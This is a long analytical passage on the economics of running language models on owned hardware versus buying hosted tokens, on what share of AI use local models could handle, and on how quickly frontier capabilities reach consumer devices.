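If only output tokens count, the Spark never pays for itself, because its electricity alone costs more than the hosted service. If prompt tokens count too, it breaks even after about 5 years of constant use against the most expensive of these hosts and about 24 years against the cheapest. A tax on hosted tokens would shorten both periods. At 5 percent use, the machine will be obsolete long before it breaks even.

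Memory bandwidth costs only slightly more on the Spark than in a data centre. Over four years of constant use, each 1,000 GB/s of the Spark's bandwidth costs about $0.66 per hour, including electricity, compared with $0.60 for an H100 rented at $2 per hour. The data centre gets far more tokens from that bandwidth because each read of the model's weights serves many users and the chip is seldom idle.

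### Why some studies find a payback within months

Pan, Chodnekar and colleagues (2025), in *A Cost-Benefit Analysis of On-Premise Large Language Model Deployment*, found ownership much more favourable. They calculated that a $2,000 RTX 5090 running a 32-billion-parameter model would pay for itself in 0.3 to 2.3 months. Part of the difference comes from their assumption, which Patil criticises, that the card generates 200 tokens per second throughout every working day, or about 127 million tokens a month. Pan and colleagues say small firms use less than 10 million tokens a month. At 10 million, the longest payback period, which is for the comparison with GPT-5, grows from 2.3 months to about 29.

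The other part comes from what the card is compared with. Pan and colleagues use the prices of leading commercial models, not a host's price for the same 32-billion-parameter model. *HyPAIC* similarly compares 5 million tokens a day from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, at $1,836 a month, with a Spark at $163 a month, including electricity and the purchase price spread over three years. But a Spark can hold at most 227 billion parameters at 4 bits, and *HyPAIC* cites an estimate of 3.5 trillion for Fable 5.

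The Spark's cost should be compared with the hosted price of the same model, because anyone satisfied with the smaller model could also buy its tokens from a host. Compared with Fable 5, which costs $50 per million output tokens, the Spark in the example would pay for itself after 29 days of constant writing if the smaller model can do the job.

A low price per token doesn't guarantee a low bill. *Inference Economics of Enterprise Coding Agents* (2026) compares one developer's use of Claude through Anthropic's paid interface with a model on an in-house server with four B200 chips. Claude cost $0.57 per million tokens processed, because most were repeated context that Anthropic bills at a discount. The developer's share of the in-house server cost $2.83 per million. Yet the Claude bill was $8,785 and the in-house bill was $2,560, because the Claude setup processed 16.9 times as many tokens.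 The in-house server would have cost $10,752, more than Claude, if the developer had been its only user.

Counting tokens would overstate the size of the switch. A provider's records would show about 15 billion fewer tokens, while the firm's own server would process only 0.9 billion.

### When running locally makes sense

People who already own a suitable computer for other reasons need to count only the electricity. For the Spark this comes to $0.33 per million tokens written, which is more than the hosted price. With four prompt tokens per written token, however, the Spark is cheaper, at $0.34 against at least $0.50 for a hosted model. A laptop with the best M4 Max chip should write about 74 tokens per second with the same model, by the two-thirds rule from the previous section. Even at its charger's full 140 watts, the electricity costs about $0.10 per million tokens, the same as the cheapest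 hosts charge.

An owner who runs many agents at once can batch their requests as a provider does. *Measured inference benchmarks on a single DGX Spark*, a post on Nvidia's developer forum, reports 74.8 tokens per second from a Qwen coding model with one request and a total of 289 with eight in parallel. With constant use, this lowers the cost from about $0.67 per million tokens to $0.17, including electricity. The software has to support batching. With Ollama, eight parallel requests raised the same model's total only from 59.2 to 60.4 tokens per second. LMSYS also found that the Spark works best with smaller models and batched requests, and considered the largest models it can load suitable for experiments rather than production.

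*Private LLM Inference on Consumer Blackwell GPUs* (2026) reports that one RTX 5090, a gaming card, can sustain 380 million tokens a day under heavy parallel load, using less than $800 of electricity a year. It puts the hardware cost at $0.01 to $0.05 per million tokens over two years. For the cost to fall even to $0.05, a $2,000 card must process about 55 million tokens a day, eleven times what *HyPAIC* assumes for its heavy user of Fable 5. A busy small company might use that many, but hardly anyone could by chatting.

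Provider margins can also affect which option is cheaper, though the evidence on them is mixed. *The Reasoning Tax* (2026) found that running the same models through a cloud provider cost 2 to 26 times as much as running them on an owned server with eight B300 chips. One test run with Qwen3-235B cost $92.07 in the cloud and $6.85 on the server. But a benchmark supplies a long queue of questions, so the server was probably much busier than it would be in an office. Using 2024 prices, Erdil estimated that hosts of Llama 3 charged less than twice what they paid to rent the chips. Analysys Mason's *AI bill shock* describes token sellers as loss-making. Margins are probably thin on small models that many companies host and wider on models with few sellers, so how much an owner could save depends heavily on the model.

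Some reasons to run a model locally have little to do with the price of a token. Analysys Mason points out that agents can run up hard-to-predict bills, whereas owned hardware caps spending. It also caps the amount of work, and slow output can waste an employee's time, which costs more than tokens do. Privacy is probably a stronger motive. A hospital or law firm may be unwilling to send its files to another company at any price, and with a model on its own machines it doesn't have to. A local model also works on a plane, in a basement or during a network failure.

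Local inference also avoids the delay of a network trip, but this helps only with very short outputs, such as a suggested next word in a text message. Erdil puts a round trip to a server at around 100 milliseconds. The Spark needs 26 milliseconds per token with the 8B model, while the fastest ordinary host in Erdil's 2024 data needed about 2.5 milliseconds, so that host would be ahead after five tokens.

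### Could the gap close?

Data-centre costs keep changing. NVIDIA quotes benchmarks from April 2026 in which gpt-oss-120b costs $0.09 per million tokens on the H100 and $0.02 on the newer B200, at 66 and 55 tokens per second for each user. The two tests used different software, so the chip doesn't account for the whole difference. The Spark runs this model at 41 tokens per second, which by the method above costs $1.21 per million tokens with constant use. The data centre is therefore 13 to 60 times cheaper at a similar speed, though the gap is somewhat smaller if NVIDIA's figures also count prompt tokens. The Spark's price has since risen from the $3,999 that Engadget gives.

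Personal machines could narrow the gap if they were built for small batches, but the Spark was not. It performs up to 500 trillion 4-bit operations per second but reads only 273 GB/s, so its b* is about 458, higher than the H100's. A chip for one user would need much more bandwidth relative to its arithmetic. Groq makes something like this, with up to 80,000 GB/s per chip, but each chip holds only about 230 MB. A 16-bit 8B model would need about 70 chips, so the design suits a data centre better than a personal machine. According to Erdil, Groq's service was only two to three times as fast as the fastest Nvidia-based service, because communication between chips takes up much of the time.

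High-bandwidth flash is a more promising candidate for personal machines. It stacks flash memory in layers to get more than ten times the capacity of the memory in data-centre chips at a similar bandwidth. The design in *HyPAIC* keeps the weights in flash and the cache in ordinary memory. A dense model reads all its weights for each token, so one that filled a 576 GB stack would generate fewer than two tokens per second at the assumed 1,000 GB/s. Flash is better suited to a mixture of experts with one user, which reads only a few percent of its weights per token. A large data-centre batch loses this benefit because it needs nearly all the experts.

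In *HyPAIC*'s simulations, one such machine running a trillion-parameter model reached up to 1.04 times the throughput of eight Sparks, which would cost about $37,600 together. But nobody has built the machine, and managing its power draw and cooling remains difficult. *HyPAIC* also comes from SK hynix, which is helping to develop this kind of flash.

Data centres could use high-bandwidth flash as well. *Exploring High-Bandwidth Flash for Modern LLM Inference* (Son, Park and colleagues, 2026) studUndies servers that use it for both weights and caches. It finds that the flash could allow larger batches, raise throughput and reduce the number of chips a model needs, provided that it reads as fast as today's memory and survives many more writes than current flash. High-bandwidth flash could therefore bring much larger models to personal machines without making their tokens cheaper than hosted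 ones.

A change in how models generate text could matter more. Batching helps because each token depends on the one before it, so generating text for a single user doesn't give the chip enough work to fill it. *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (2026) raises the possibility of an algorithm that doesn't generate text one token at a time, similar to the diffusion models used for images. If a model could write a whole paragraph at once, one user could keep the arithmetic units busy, much as a long prompt does now, and the data centre would lose much of its batching advantage.

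A data centre would keep its advantage in utilisation however good the chip in a home machine is. A machine that works 72 minutes a day spreads its purchase price over a twentieth as many tokens as the same machine running without pause, and only more work can narrow that gap. Adel El Hallak, the Nvidia executive interviewed by Tom's Guide, leaves jobs running overnight on his Spark and says he feels guilty when he forgets. If agents make such habits common, the cost of idle hardware will fall, though mostly for owners with enough work to keep their machines busy overnight.

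## How much of present AI use could local models handle?

People who already own a capable computer can use it whenever its answers are good enough, even if a data centre is cheaper per token. *Intelligence per Watt* (Saad-Falcon, Narayan and colleagues, 2025), a study by researchers at Stanford University and the hosting company Together AI, reports that local models can successfully answer 88.7 percent of chat and reasoning queries. The figure covers only single questions with single answers and assumes a perfect choice among more than 20 models, so it is not an estimate for all AI use. If local models could handle that share of all use, a meter in the data centres could end up missing most of it.

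### What the study measured

The study uses about a million queries. Half a million are real ChatGPT prompts from a collection called WildChat, and another half a million come from NaturalReasoning, a set of questions mostly about science, mathematics and computing. The rest are multiple-choice questions, with 12,000 from MMLU Pro, which covers general knowledge, and 26,500 from SuperGPQA, which covers 285 graduate-level fields.

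The researchers ran these queries on more than 20 models with at most 20 billion active parameters, and measured power use on chips ranging from Apple's M4 Max to Nvidia's data-centre B200. The limit applies only to active parameters, so gpt-oss-120b qualified, a mixture-of-experts model that fits on a Mac with 128 GB of memory but not on an ordinary laptop.

The metric in the title is defined as

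intelligence per watt = average accuracy ÷ average power in watts

It leaves out time, so a slow chip that draws little power scores well. With the same 4-bit model, an iPhone 16 Pro takes ten times as long to answer as the M4 Max but scores about seven times as high, because it draws 9.5 watts instead of 240.

### Which figures assume a perfect choice of model?

The 88.7 percent is the share of queries that at least one local model got right. The best single model, gpt-oss-120b, averaged 71.4 percent. The study's other headline result also refers to single models, with the score rising from 23.2 percent in 2023 (Mixtral 8x7B) to 48.7 percent in 2024 (Llama 3.1 8B) and 71.3 percent in 2025 (gpt-oss-120b).

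| Figure | What it describes | Perfect choice of model? |
|---|---|---|
| 88.7% of queries | At least one of 20+ local models succeeds | Yes |
| 71.4% of queries | gpt-oss-120b alone | No |
| 23.2% → 48.7% → 71.3% | One leading local model per year | No |
| 74–80% savings | Splitting work between device and cloud with no routing errors | Yes |
| 59–64% savings | The same, with 80% of routing decisions correct | No |

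To reach 88.7 percent, a user would need all the models at hand, plus software that could always pick one that would be right before any had answered. The figure also includes lucky guesses. MMLU Pro questions have ten options, so if 20 models guessed independently at random, at least one would be right 88 percent of the time (1 − 0.9<sup>20</sup>). The local models' combined score on that test was 92.4 percent. They weren't guessing at random, but a best-of-20 score is hard to interpret when chance alone could come so close. Saad-Falcon and colleagues acknowledge that their local models together beat the frontier models on three of the four sources partly because the comparison took the best of more than 20 local answers but of only three frontier ones.

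The 71.4 percent is a plain average of four scores, so 12,000 multiple-choice questions count as much as half a million chats. Weighted by the number of queries, gpt-oss-120b's score is about 76 percent. The share of NaturalReasoning questions that at least one local model could answer is 88.3 percent in the main results but 63.0 percent in an appendix. The appendix figure is lower than the 64.9 percent that gpt-oss-120b scored alone, so those two figures can't be based on the same models, questions and grading.

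Models that fit on smaller machines score lower. The 12 GB gpt-oss-20b averaged 66.7 percent, Qwen3-14B about 60 percent and Qwen3-4B just under 50 percent. On the iPhone, a 4-bit version of Qwen3-4B correctly answered 38 percent of a subset of the queries and took 37 seconds per query.

### How good is the yardstick?

gpt-oss-120b failed about 29 percent of these queries on average, but frontier models fail some of them too. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the best average, at 80.3 percent, so switching from it to gpt-oss-120b would lower the success rate by about 9 percentage points.

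The true loss is probably larger, because the chat test doesn't seem to distinguish between good models. Chat prompts have no answer key, so a judging model compared each answer with one from Qwen3-235B, an open-weight model, and counted a win or a tie as a success. On this test, gpt-oss-120b succeeded on 89 percent of chats and GPT-5 on 82 percent. But gpt-oss-120b was probably not the better assistant, since it averaged about 66 percent on the three sources with fixed answers, compared with 78 percent for GPT-5.

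The results also vary by subject. The local models together handled more than 93 percent of queries in creative fields and the humanities, but only about 60 percent in architecture and engineering. Arts, design, entertainment or media accounted for 47 percent of the chat prompts, which raises the models' chat score.

The choice of queries also favours local models. Each query is a single turn, with no follow-up questions or tools. Saad-Falcon and colleagues also removed chat prompts longer than 32,000 characters, or roughly 8,000 tokens. They list long conversations, agents and long documents among the uses their main study leaves out.

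The frontier models in the comparison date from October 2025. By June 2026, the developers studied in *TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) were already using GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. People tend to bring harder work to better models, so local models could answer a growing share of a fixed set of old queries without handling a larger share of current queries.

### Efficiency on the device and in the cloud

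Intelligence per watt rose 5.3-fold between 2023 and 2025. Saad-Falcon and colleagues attribute a factor of 3.1 to better models and 1.7 to better hardware. The model factor is the rise in accuracy from 23.2% to 71.3%. The hardware factor reflects lower power. Dividing accuracy by the reported intelligence per watt gives about 293 watts for the 2023 pairing of model and chip, and 171 watts for the 2025 one. The split is approximate because the choice of model also affects how much power a chip draws.

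Local chips remain less efficient than data-centre chips. With the same Qwen3 models, the B200 gets about 1.4 times as much accuracy per watt as the M4 Max. It also finishes sooner, so it gets 1.6 to 2.3 times as much accuracy per joule. These figures come from running one query at a time, which is normal for a laptop but wasteful for a data centre. When the B200 processes 64 queries together, its lead in accuracy per joule with gpt-oss-120b grows to about 31 times. The measurements cover only the chips, so they leave out cooling.

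### What would splitting the work save?

A router is software that assigns each query to a model. Saad-Falcon and colleagues simulated one handling 80.2 million queries in a day. It could send each query to one of four small models on M4 Max machines or to Qwen3-235B on a data-centre chip that processed 16 queries at a time. With perfect routing, 80.7 percent of the queries stayed local, which saved 80 percent of the energy, 77 percent of the computation and 74 percent of the cost compared with sending everything to the large model.

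A router that was right 80 percent of the time saved 64, 62 and 59 percent. These are almost exactly four-fifths of what a perfect router would save, because the simulation sends every misrouted query to the cloud. A real router would also keep some hard queries on the device, where the user would get a wrong answer or have to ask again.

Most of the savings come from using a smaller model, as Saad-Falcon and colleagues point out, and a provider can do that in its own data centre. Their cost estimates use the prices that hosting companies charge for each model's tokens, so the cost saving is roughly what a customer would get by buying a small model's tokens for easy queries and a large model's for hard ones. Both purchases would still appear on a token bill.

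In *Maximizing American Gross Domestic Intelligence with Hybrid Inference*, Dunnmon, Narayan and colleagues argue that the United States should route some AI queries to the idle chips in its laptops and phones. They estimate this would add 30 to 40 percent to the country's usable inference capacity. Three of the four authors also worked on the Stanford study, and they too expect the hardest queries to go to the cloud.

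### How do local models do as agents?

A later revision of *Intelligence per Watt* adds a small test of agents. It uses 165 tasks from GAIA, a test of general assistants that can use tools, and 80 from Terminal-Bench, in which an agent operates a computer from the command line. The researchers ran open-weight models on an M4 Max with 128 GB of memory and on a server with eight H100 chips.

| Test and model | M4 Max | Eight H100s |
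|---|---|---|
| GAIA, MiniMax-M2.5 | 14.2% | 16.4% |
| GAIA, Qwen3-30B | 6.4% | 8.6% |
| Terminal-Bench, MiniMax-M2.5 | 37.5% | 39.7% |
| Terminal-Bench, gpt-oss-120b | 28.2% | 30.4% |

Saad-Falcon and colleagues conclude that the pattern from single queries carries over to agents, because moving a model to the Mac lowered its score by only about 2 percentage points in a test they call a sanity check. This shows only that compressing a model to fit the Mac does little harm. The test includes no closed frontier model, so it doesn't show that a local model can replace one as an agent. At best, local models failed 62 percent of Terminal-Bench tasks and 86 percent of GAIA tasks, far worse than the study's results for chat. The Mac also took about 11 times as long as the server.

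Small models released since then are better agents, at least on shorter jobs, as PrismML's scores for the full Qwen3.8-27B showed.

### Why a share of queries is not a share of tokens

Devices can answer most requests yet process a small share of the tokens, as in the small-town example, and that share falls as agent jobs in the cloud get longer. Suppose that 90 of every 100 requests are 500-token chats that run on people's own devices, and the other ten are 200,000-token agent jobs that run in the cloud. The devices then process only 45,000 of 2,045,000 tokens, or about 2 percent.

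The example assumes that an agent job takes 400 times as many tokens as a chat, which is, if anything, too low. For *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026), Bai, Huang and colleagues ran eight models as agents on SWE-bench Verified. On average, a task took 1,200 times as many tokens as a multi-round chat about code and 3,500 times as many as a single-round reasoning question. Most of the tokens were input, because an agent sends its growing conversation back to the model at every step.

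Zhu and colleagues recorded how 43 developers used two coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, in their daily work. The 4,265 sessions averaged 12.9 million tokens each. About 95 percent of these tokens were old text that the provider reread from its key-value cache, usually charging about a tenth of the price of new input. Without the rereads, a session averaged about 590,000 tokens. Users gave about nine instructions per session. The example's result therefore depends on whether a "job" means a session or an instruction, and on whether the meter counts rereads.

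| Size of each agent job | Basis | Share of tokens on devices |
|---|---|---|
| 64,000 | One instruction, without rereads | 6.6% |
| 200,000 | The example | 2.2% |
| 590,000 | One session, without rereads | 0.8% |
| 1.4 million | One instruction, with rereads | 0.3% |
| 12.9 million | One session, with rereads | 0.03% |

A few very large sessions pull these averages up. At list prices, the average session would have cost $9.70, but the median session only $0.61. The average is still the right figure for estimating a share of all tokens, because the total includes those large sessions.

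A router could keep some of an agent's trivial steps on the device, but this makes sense mainly when the small model can do them from a short excerpt of the context. *Local-Splitter* (2026), a study of ways to divide coding work between a local and a cloud model, uses synthetic workloads built so that about 25 percent of requests are trivial in editing sessions and 45 percent when an engineer asks for explanations of code. The editing requests have only 8,000 to 20,000 tokens of input, whereas the median step in Zhu and colleagues' data came with about 119,000 tokens of earlier context and produced only 214 tokens of output. PrismML's prompt speeds showed that an Apple laptop needs minutes to read that much text.

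### What do people use AI for now?

The best data on the mix of use come from OpenRouter, a service that passes paid requests to more than 400 models run by many companies. OpenRouter's *State of AI* (2026) describes a shift from single answers to work with many steps and tools, and that shift has since accelerated. *The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market* (Borri, Cheremukhin and colleagues, 2026) counts a token as agentic if it belongs to a response that ends by calling a tool. By that definition, agents' share of OpenRouter's tokens rose from 8.5 percent in September 2025 to 76.8 percent in September 2026. Agentic tokens grew about 200-fold over the year, and non-agentic tokens also grew, by nearly sixfold.

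Borri and colleagues also report what a sample of requests from June to October 2026 was for:

| Type of task | Share of requests | Share of tokens | Share of spending | Tokens per request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent tasks, such as running a workflow | 13.7% | 33.3% | 29.4% | 48,282 |
| Coding | 10.8% | 33.2% | 27.1% | 61,007 |
| Extracting and converting data | 18.8% | 6.4% | 9.2% | 6,783 |
| Everything else | 56.7% | 27.1% | 34.4% | 9,477 |

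If every request other than agent tasks and coding moved to people's own devices, OpenRouter would lose 75.5 percent of its requests but only 33.5 percent of its tokens. This gap is much narrower than in the example with 90 chats, partly because the requests that moved average thousands of tokens rather than 500. OpenRouter also counts every call to a model as a request, and an agent makes many calls per job. Zhu and colleagues found an average of 8.8 calls for each instruction. If that average held on OpenRouter, the requests that moved would be about 96 percent of all jobs but still 33.5 percent of tokens.

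Open-weight models process 69 percent of the sampled tokens on OpenRouter, including 72 percent of those for agent tasks. Customers could download these models, but they pay hosting companies by the token to run them. Many of the models may be too large for the customers' own machines, and hosting is usually cheaper.

OpenRouter's customers are not typical AI users. Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski (2026), in *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure*, estimate that the service handles about 2 percent of the world's tokens and say it probably overrepresents developers and other sophisticated users. Its data also leave out models that people run locally. On ChatGPT, by contrast, 77 percent of queries sought practical guidance, information or help with writing, according to an OpenAI study cited by Saad-Falcon and colleagues. Local models are best at this kind of work, so devices could plausibly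 take over a large share of consumer requests. But by Bai and colleagues' ratio, agents would use half of all tokens even if there were only one coding job for every 1,200 chats.

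## How fast do frontier capabilities reach hardware that people own?

Small models keep improving, so the share of AI work that devices could take over may grow. Epoch AI, an AI research institute, estimated in 2025 that the best models that fit on one gaming graphics card perform as well as the world's best models did 6 to 12 months earlier. Newer data show lags of about five months to more than a year, depending on the test. If this pattern holds, a well-equipped home could soon do much of what only a data centre can do today, without metered usage.

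### Six to twelve months on one gaming card

Epoch first calculated how large a model Nvidia's 32 GB RTX 5090 can hold. A 4-bit file averages 0.54 bytes per parameter, so 40 billion parameters take 21.6 GB. A conversation of 8,000 tokens adds about 7.1 GB of cache, and the software adds about 2.1 GB, for a total of 30.8 GB. For the older RTX 4090, which has 24 GB, Epoch set the limit at 28 billion parameters.

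Reasoning models can write 20,000 tokens in one answer. Under Epoch's assumptions, caching that many tokens would leave enough memory for a model with only about 25 billion parameters. Newer designs mostly avoid this problem. Qwen3.6-27B, for example, needs only 1.3 GB to cache 20,000 tokens.

Epoch drew two trend lines for each of four measures, one through the record scores of models within the size limit and one through the record scores of all models. The lag is the average time gap between the two lines.

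| Measure | What it tests | Average lag |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | A composite of many tests, including the next two | 6.3 months |
| MMLU-Pro | General knowledge | 7.3 months |
| GPQA-Diamond | Graduate-level science questions | 7.4 months |
| LM Arena | Users' votes on which of two answers is better | 12.4 months |

In July 2025, for example, LG's EXAONE 4.0 32B scored 74 on GPQA-Diamond, one point below OpenAI's o1 from December 2024. Epoch's data end in August 2025.

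Epoch warns that developers are more likely to tune small open models to particular benchmarks, so the lag in real use may be somewhat longer. Microsoft's 15-billion-parameter Phi-4, released in December 2024, is a likely case in Epoch's own data. It scored 57.5 on GPQA-Diamond, about six months after Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 54 in June. But on LM Arena, where users bring their own questions, Phi-4 ranked below the GPT-4 of June 2023, which puts it at least 18 months behind.

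### An update from a broader index

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into a single scale. Epoch AI's data from 1 September 2026 include several small models, which allows a rough update. The table below lists four that set records among the models known to fit Epoch's size limit, plus one very large open-weight model for comparison. Each model's lag is the time between the first release of any higher-scoring model and its own release.

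| Model | Parameters | Released | Score | First higher score | Lag | Points behind the frontier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 15 billion | Dec 2024 | 131.0 | Sept 2024 | 3 months | 6 |
| Magistral Small | 24 billion | June 2025 | 134.2 | Sept 2024 | 9 months | 13 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 21 billion | Aug 2025 | 136.8 | Dec 2024 | 8 months | 11 |
| Qwen3.6 35B-A3B | 36 billion | April 2026 | 145.0 | April 2025 | 12 months | 14 |
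| Kimi K3 | 2,800 billion | July 2026 | 157.3 | March 2026 | 4 months | 5 |

By this method, the best small model of April 2026 was a year behind the frontier, at the long end of Epoch's range. The lag seems to have grown since 2024, especially if Phi-4's score is partly due to tuning. But the index covers few small models, and its scores are uncertain. Epoch's 90 percent interval for Qwen3.6 runs from 142.1 to 148.1, which means a lag of 8 to 16 months. The index also leaves out Qwen3.8-27B, a stronger model from the summer of 2026.

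All these lags are for a gaming card that cost up to $2,500. The largest model that an iPhone can run at reading speed has about 7 billion parameters, and models of that size are further behind. *Comparisons of Small Open Source AI Models (4B-40B)*, a ranking by the model-testing company Artificial Analysis, gave K2 Horizon 7B 263 points in November 2026, slightly more than the 254 for Google's Gemma 4 31B from that April. Gemma 4 scored about the same as o1 on Epoch's index. Combining two indexes this way is crude, but it suggests that a high-end phone can now hold a model comparable to the frontier of December 2024, about two years ago.

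### The best open weights don't fit at home

News reports often give a shorter lag because they cover open-weight models of any size. In May 2026, Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson of Epoch AI found that since January the best open-weight models had been four months behind the best closed models, whose developers sell access but don't publish the weights. Epoch AI's earlier estimate, from October 2025, was three months.

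For each day, Edwards and Emberson took the best open-weight model available and found the most recent date on which the frontier was not significantly better. This test allows for error in the scores, so an open model can count as having caught up even if its estimated score is slightly lower. If the open model must have a higher score, the lag grows from four months to six.

Some open-weight models are too large for almost anyone to run on their own hardware. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 has a trillion parameters and, according to Engadget, needs around 600 GB of memory at 4 bits, which is as much as 19 RTX 5090 cards have. Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026) gives it 54 points at the end of April, when GPT-5.5 led with 60. The best open-weight model that fits on a gaming card had 42 that month. That model trailed GPT-5.5 by 18 points, and two-thirds of that gap was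 between it and Kimi K2.6, which is also open-weight.

The four-month lag matters for companies that can run a server, and for governments worried about who can get hold of a capability. The lag of up to a year or so applies to people with a good home computer.

### Tests that are harder to train for

A developer can tune a model to a public benchmark, either deliberately or by accidentally including its questions in the training data. *How far behind are open models*, a 2026 analysis by the team behind the private coding test WeirdML, compares open and closed models on nine public benchmarks and eight private ones, whose questions are not openly available.

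For each benchmark, the method measures the time between a closed model first reaching a given score, such as 50 percent, and an open model first reaching it. OpenAI released o1-preview on 12 September 2024, and DeepSeek's R1 reached several of the same scores on 20 January 2025, so each of these counts as a gap of 4.3 months. About 110 such measurements give a current gap of 4 to 6 months on public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months on private ones. On both kinds of benchmark, the gap was smallest when R1 came out and has grown since.

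Some of the difference may come from the testing. Evaluators often run Chinese open models through outside hosting companies to keep their questions private, and a faulty setup can lower the scores. Several of the private benchmarks are also not fully private, and the known leaks favour closed models. However, the WeirdML team suspects that the gap is even larger on real work, because the big closed developers have more business customers and learn from how those customers use the models. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that open models trail by about 7 months on another test, which asks models to reason about 60 photographs of IKEA furniture under assembly.

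None of these results is specific to models that fit on a gaming card. If the lag for those models were also four months longer on private tests, Epoch's range of 6 to 12 months would become 10 to 16 months. If the lag were twice as long, as it nearly is for open models in general, the range would become 12 to 24 months. Epoch's statement that frontier capabilities reach consumer hardware within a year is therefore better supported for exam-style questions than for unfamiliar tasks.

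### What makes a capability shrink?

Epoch lists the original GPT-4 at 1.8 trillion parameters, a figure OpenAI has never confirmed. At 4 bits per parameter, a model that size would need 900 GB of memory. In June 2024 Google released Gemma 2 27B, which beat the GPT-4 of a year earlier on both GPQA-Diamond and LM Arena. It needs 13.5 GB at the same precision, so the memory required for roughly that level of capability had fallen by a factor of 67.

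Hardware contributed little, since a gaming card's memory grew by only a third from the RTX 4090 to the RTX 5090. Memory is also expensive. Engadget found a 32 GB kit for an ordinary PC at $434. Compressing a model to 4 bits helps more, but a developer can do this only once. Going from 4 bits to 2 would roughly double the number of parameters a card can hold, with the losses described earlier.

Most of the gain comes from better training. Three models of the same size show how quickly training can improve performance, based on Artificial Analysis scores that Epoch collected in 2025. Alibaba's Qwen2.5 32B scored 26 in September 2024. In January 2025, DeepSeek released a version of the Qwen model that it had trained on the output of R1, its much larger reasoning model, and this version scored 41. Alibaba's own reasoning model, QwQ-32B, scored 48 in March. A user could have switched from the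 first model to the third without changing graphics cards.

DeepSeek's version is an example of distillation. A large model answers many questions and writes out its reasoning, developers keep the good answers, and the small model trains on them until it produces similar text. This costs far less than discovering the method of reasoning from scratch, but somebody has to build the large model first. Distillation therefore spreads a capability quickly without advancing the frontier. A closed developer can make distillation harder by hiding its models' reasoning or blocking customers who collect answers in bulk. Neither measure works for a model whose weights are public, as R1's are.

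Better designs lower the cost of training as well. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025) reports that DeepSeek-V3, the model underlying R1, used a tenth of the training computation of Llama 3, the next best open model. DeepSeek compressed the key-value cache, refined the mixture-of-experts design and trained the model to predict several tokens at a time. When good models cost less to train, more companies can afford to make one and give it away.

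Small models retain some abilities less well than others. DeepSeek's distillation raised Qwen's score on GPQA-Diamond from 47 to 62, but its score on MMLU-Pro, which depends more on knowledge, rose only from 70 to 74. Artificial Analysis' *Sub-32B open weights models now offer GPT-5 level intelligence* (2026) found the same weakness in newer models. On its AA-Omniscience test, which rewards factual recall and penalises wrong guesses, GPT-5 scored −10, Alibaba's Qwen3.5 27B scored −42, and a Qwen3.5 model with 397 billion parameters scored −30. Storing facts seems to require parameters, and more reasoning doesn't supply a fact that the model hasn't stored. A local model can look facts up online, but it then has to read more text.

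### How fast is efficiency improving?

Published estimates of the yearly gain range from less than twofold to a thousandfold, mostly because they measure different things. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, looked at what it costs to run a whole benchmark. They multiplied the tokens each model used by the lowest prices that providers charged between April 2024 and October 2025, and then fitted

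log(price) = β<sub>0</sub> + β<sub>1</sub> × performance + β<sub>2</sub> × time

where performance is the benchmark score on a logit scale, which stretches out differences near 0 and 100 percent. The coefficient β<sub>2</sub> shows how fast the price falls when the score stays the same. Among models that no earlier model had beaten on both price and score, it fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. When the researchers included all models, the decline was smaller by almost a factor of two.

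Part of that decline comes from cheaper chips and competition between providers. To isolate the effect of better methods, Gundlach and colleagues used only open-weight models, which are hard to overprice because many companies can host them, and removed the effect of falling hardware prices. The remaining decline was a factor of about 3 a year.

| What gets cheaper or better | Yearly factor | Source |
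|---|---|---|
| Running a benchmark at a fixed score | 5–10 | Gundlach and colleagues |
| The same, without chip prices and competition | about 3 | Gundlach and colleagues |
| One token from a model of fixed performance | 10–1,000 | Cottier and colleagues, cited by Gundlach and colleagues |
| One correct answer to a mathematics problem | 3.2 or 24.5, depending on the test | Erol and colleagues, cited by Gundlach and colleagues |
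| Training, through better methods and data | 3 | Epoch AI |
| Accuracy per watt, one query at a time | about 2.3 | Saad-Falcon and colleagues |

The figures based on token prices are the largest because they don't account for how many tokens a model uses. A reasoning model can have a lower price per token than its predecessor and still cost more per answer. The last row is based on a 5.3-fold gain over two years. Better models contributed a factor of 3.1 to that gain. Gundlach and colleagues cite this factor as similar to their own estimate, but it works out to only about 1.8 a year.

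How fast prices fall depends as much on the level of performance as on the measure. The price of achieving the highest scores on GPQA-Diamond fell 31-fold a year, while the price of achieving the lowest fell only 1.7-fold. A capability seems to get cheaper fastest soon after it first appears, when developers have had little time to make it efficient. The evidence for coding agents is thin. Gundlach and colleagues had only 21 data points for SWE-bench Verified, too few to rule out the possibility of no progress.

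Someone with a laptop should expect less progress than the price trend suggests, because a provider can cut its price by batching more users together or accepting a thinner margin, and neither makes the laptop faster. The factor of 3 is a better guide, but it covers only the amount of calculation, and the model also has to fit in the laptop's memory. A mixture-of-experts design, for example, reduces the calculation but not the memory needed.

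### A fixed capability gets cheaper while the frontier moves on

The price of reaching a given benchmark score fell quickly, but Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running a benchmark on current models stayed flat or rose. Developers used the savings to build larger models that reason for longer. A single run of SWE-bench Verified cost thousands of dollars with some models.

If a difficult programming job costs $10 on this year's best model and prices fall by a factor of 5 to 10 each year, the same job will cost $1 to $2 next year and 10 to 40 cents the year after. By then it may well run on a home computer, with no metered charge. But next year's best model can do jobs that no model could do before. Those jobs still run on metered data-centre compute and may cost $10 or more.

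In Artificial Analysis' scores from 13 April 2026, all on the same version of one index, Qwen3.5 27B scored 42, level with the medium setting of GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier. GPT-5 also has a high setting, so calling Qwen3.5 27B "GPT-5 level" somewhat overstates its ability. Google's small models had climbed from 10 with Gemma 3, a model from March 2025, to 39 with Gemma 4 31B, which, unlike Gemma 3, reasons before answering. The leading models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, scored 57. People could now do at home much of the work that had needed a frontier model in August 2025, but they still had to buy tokens to use the best models.

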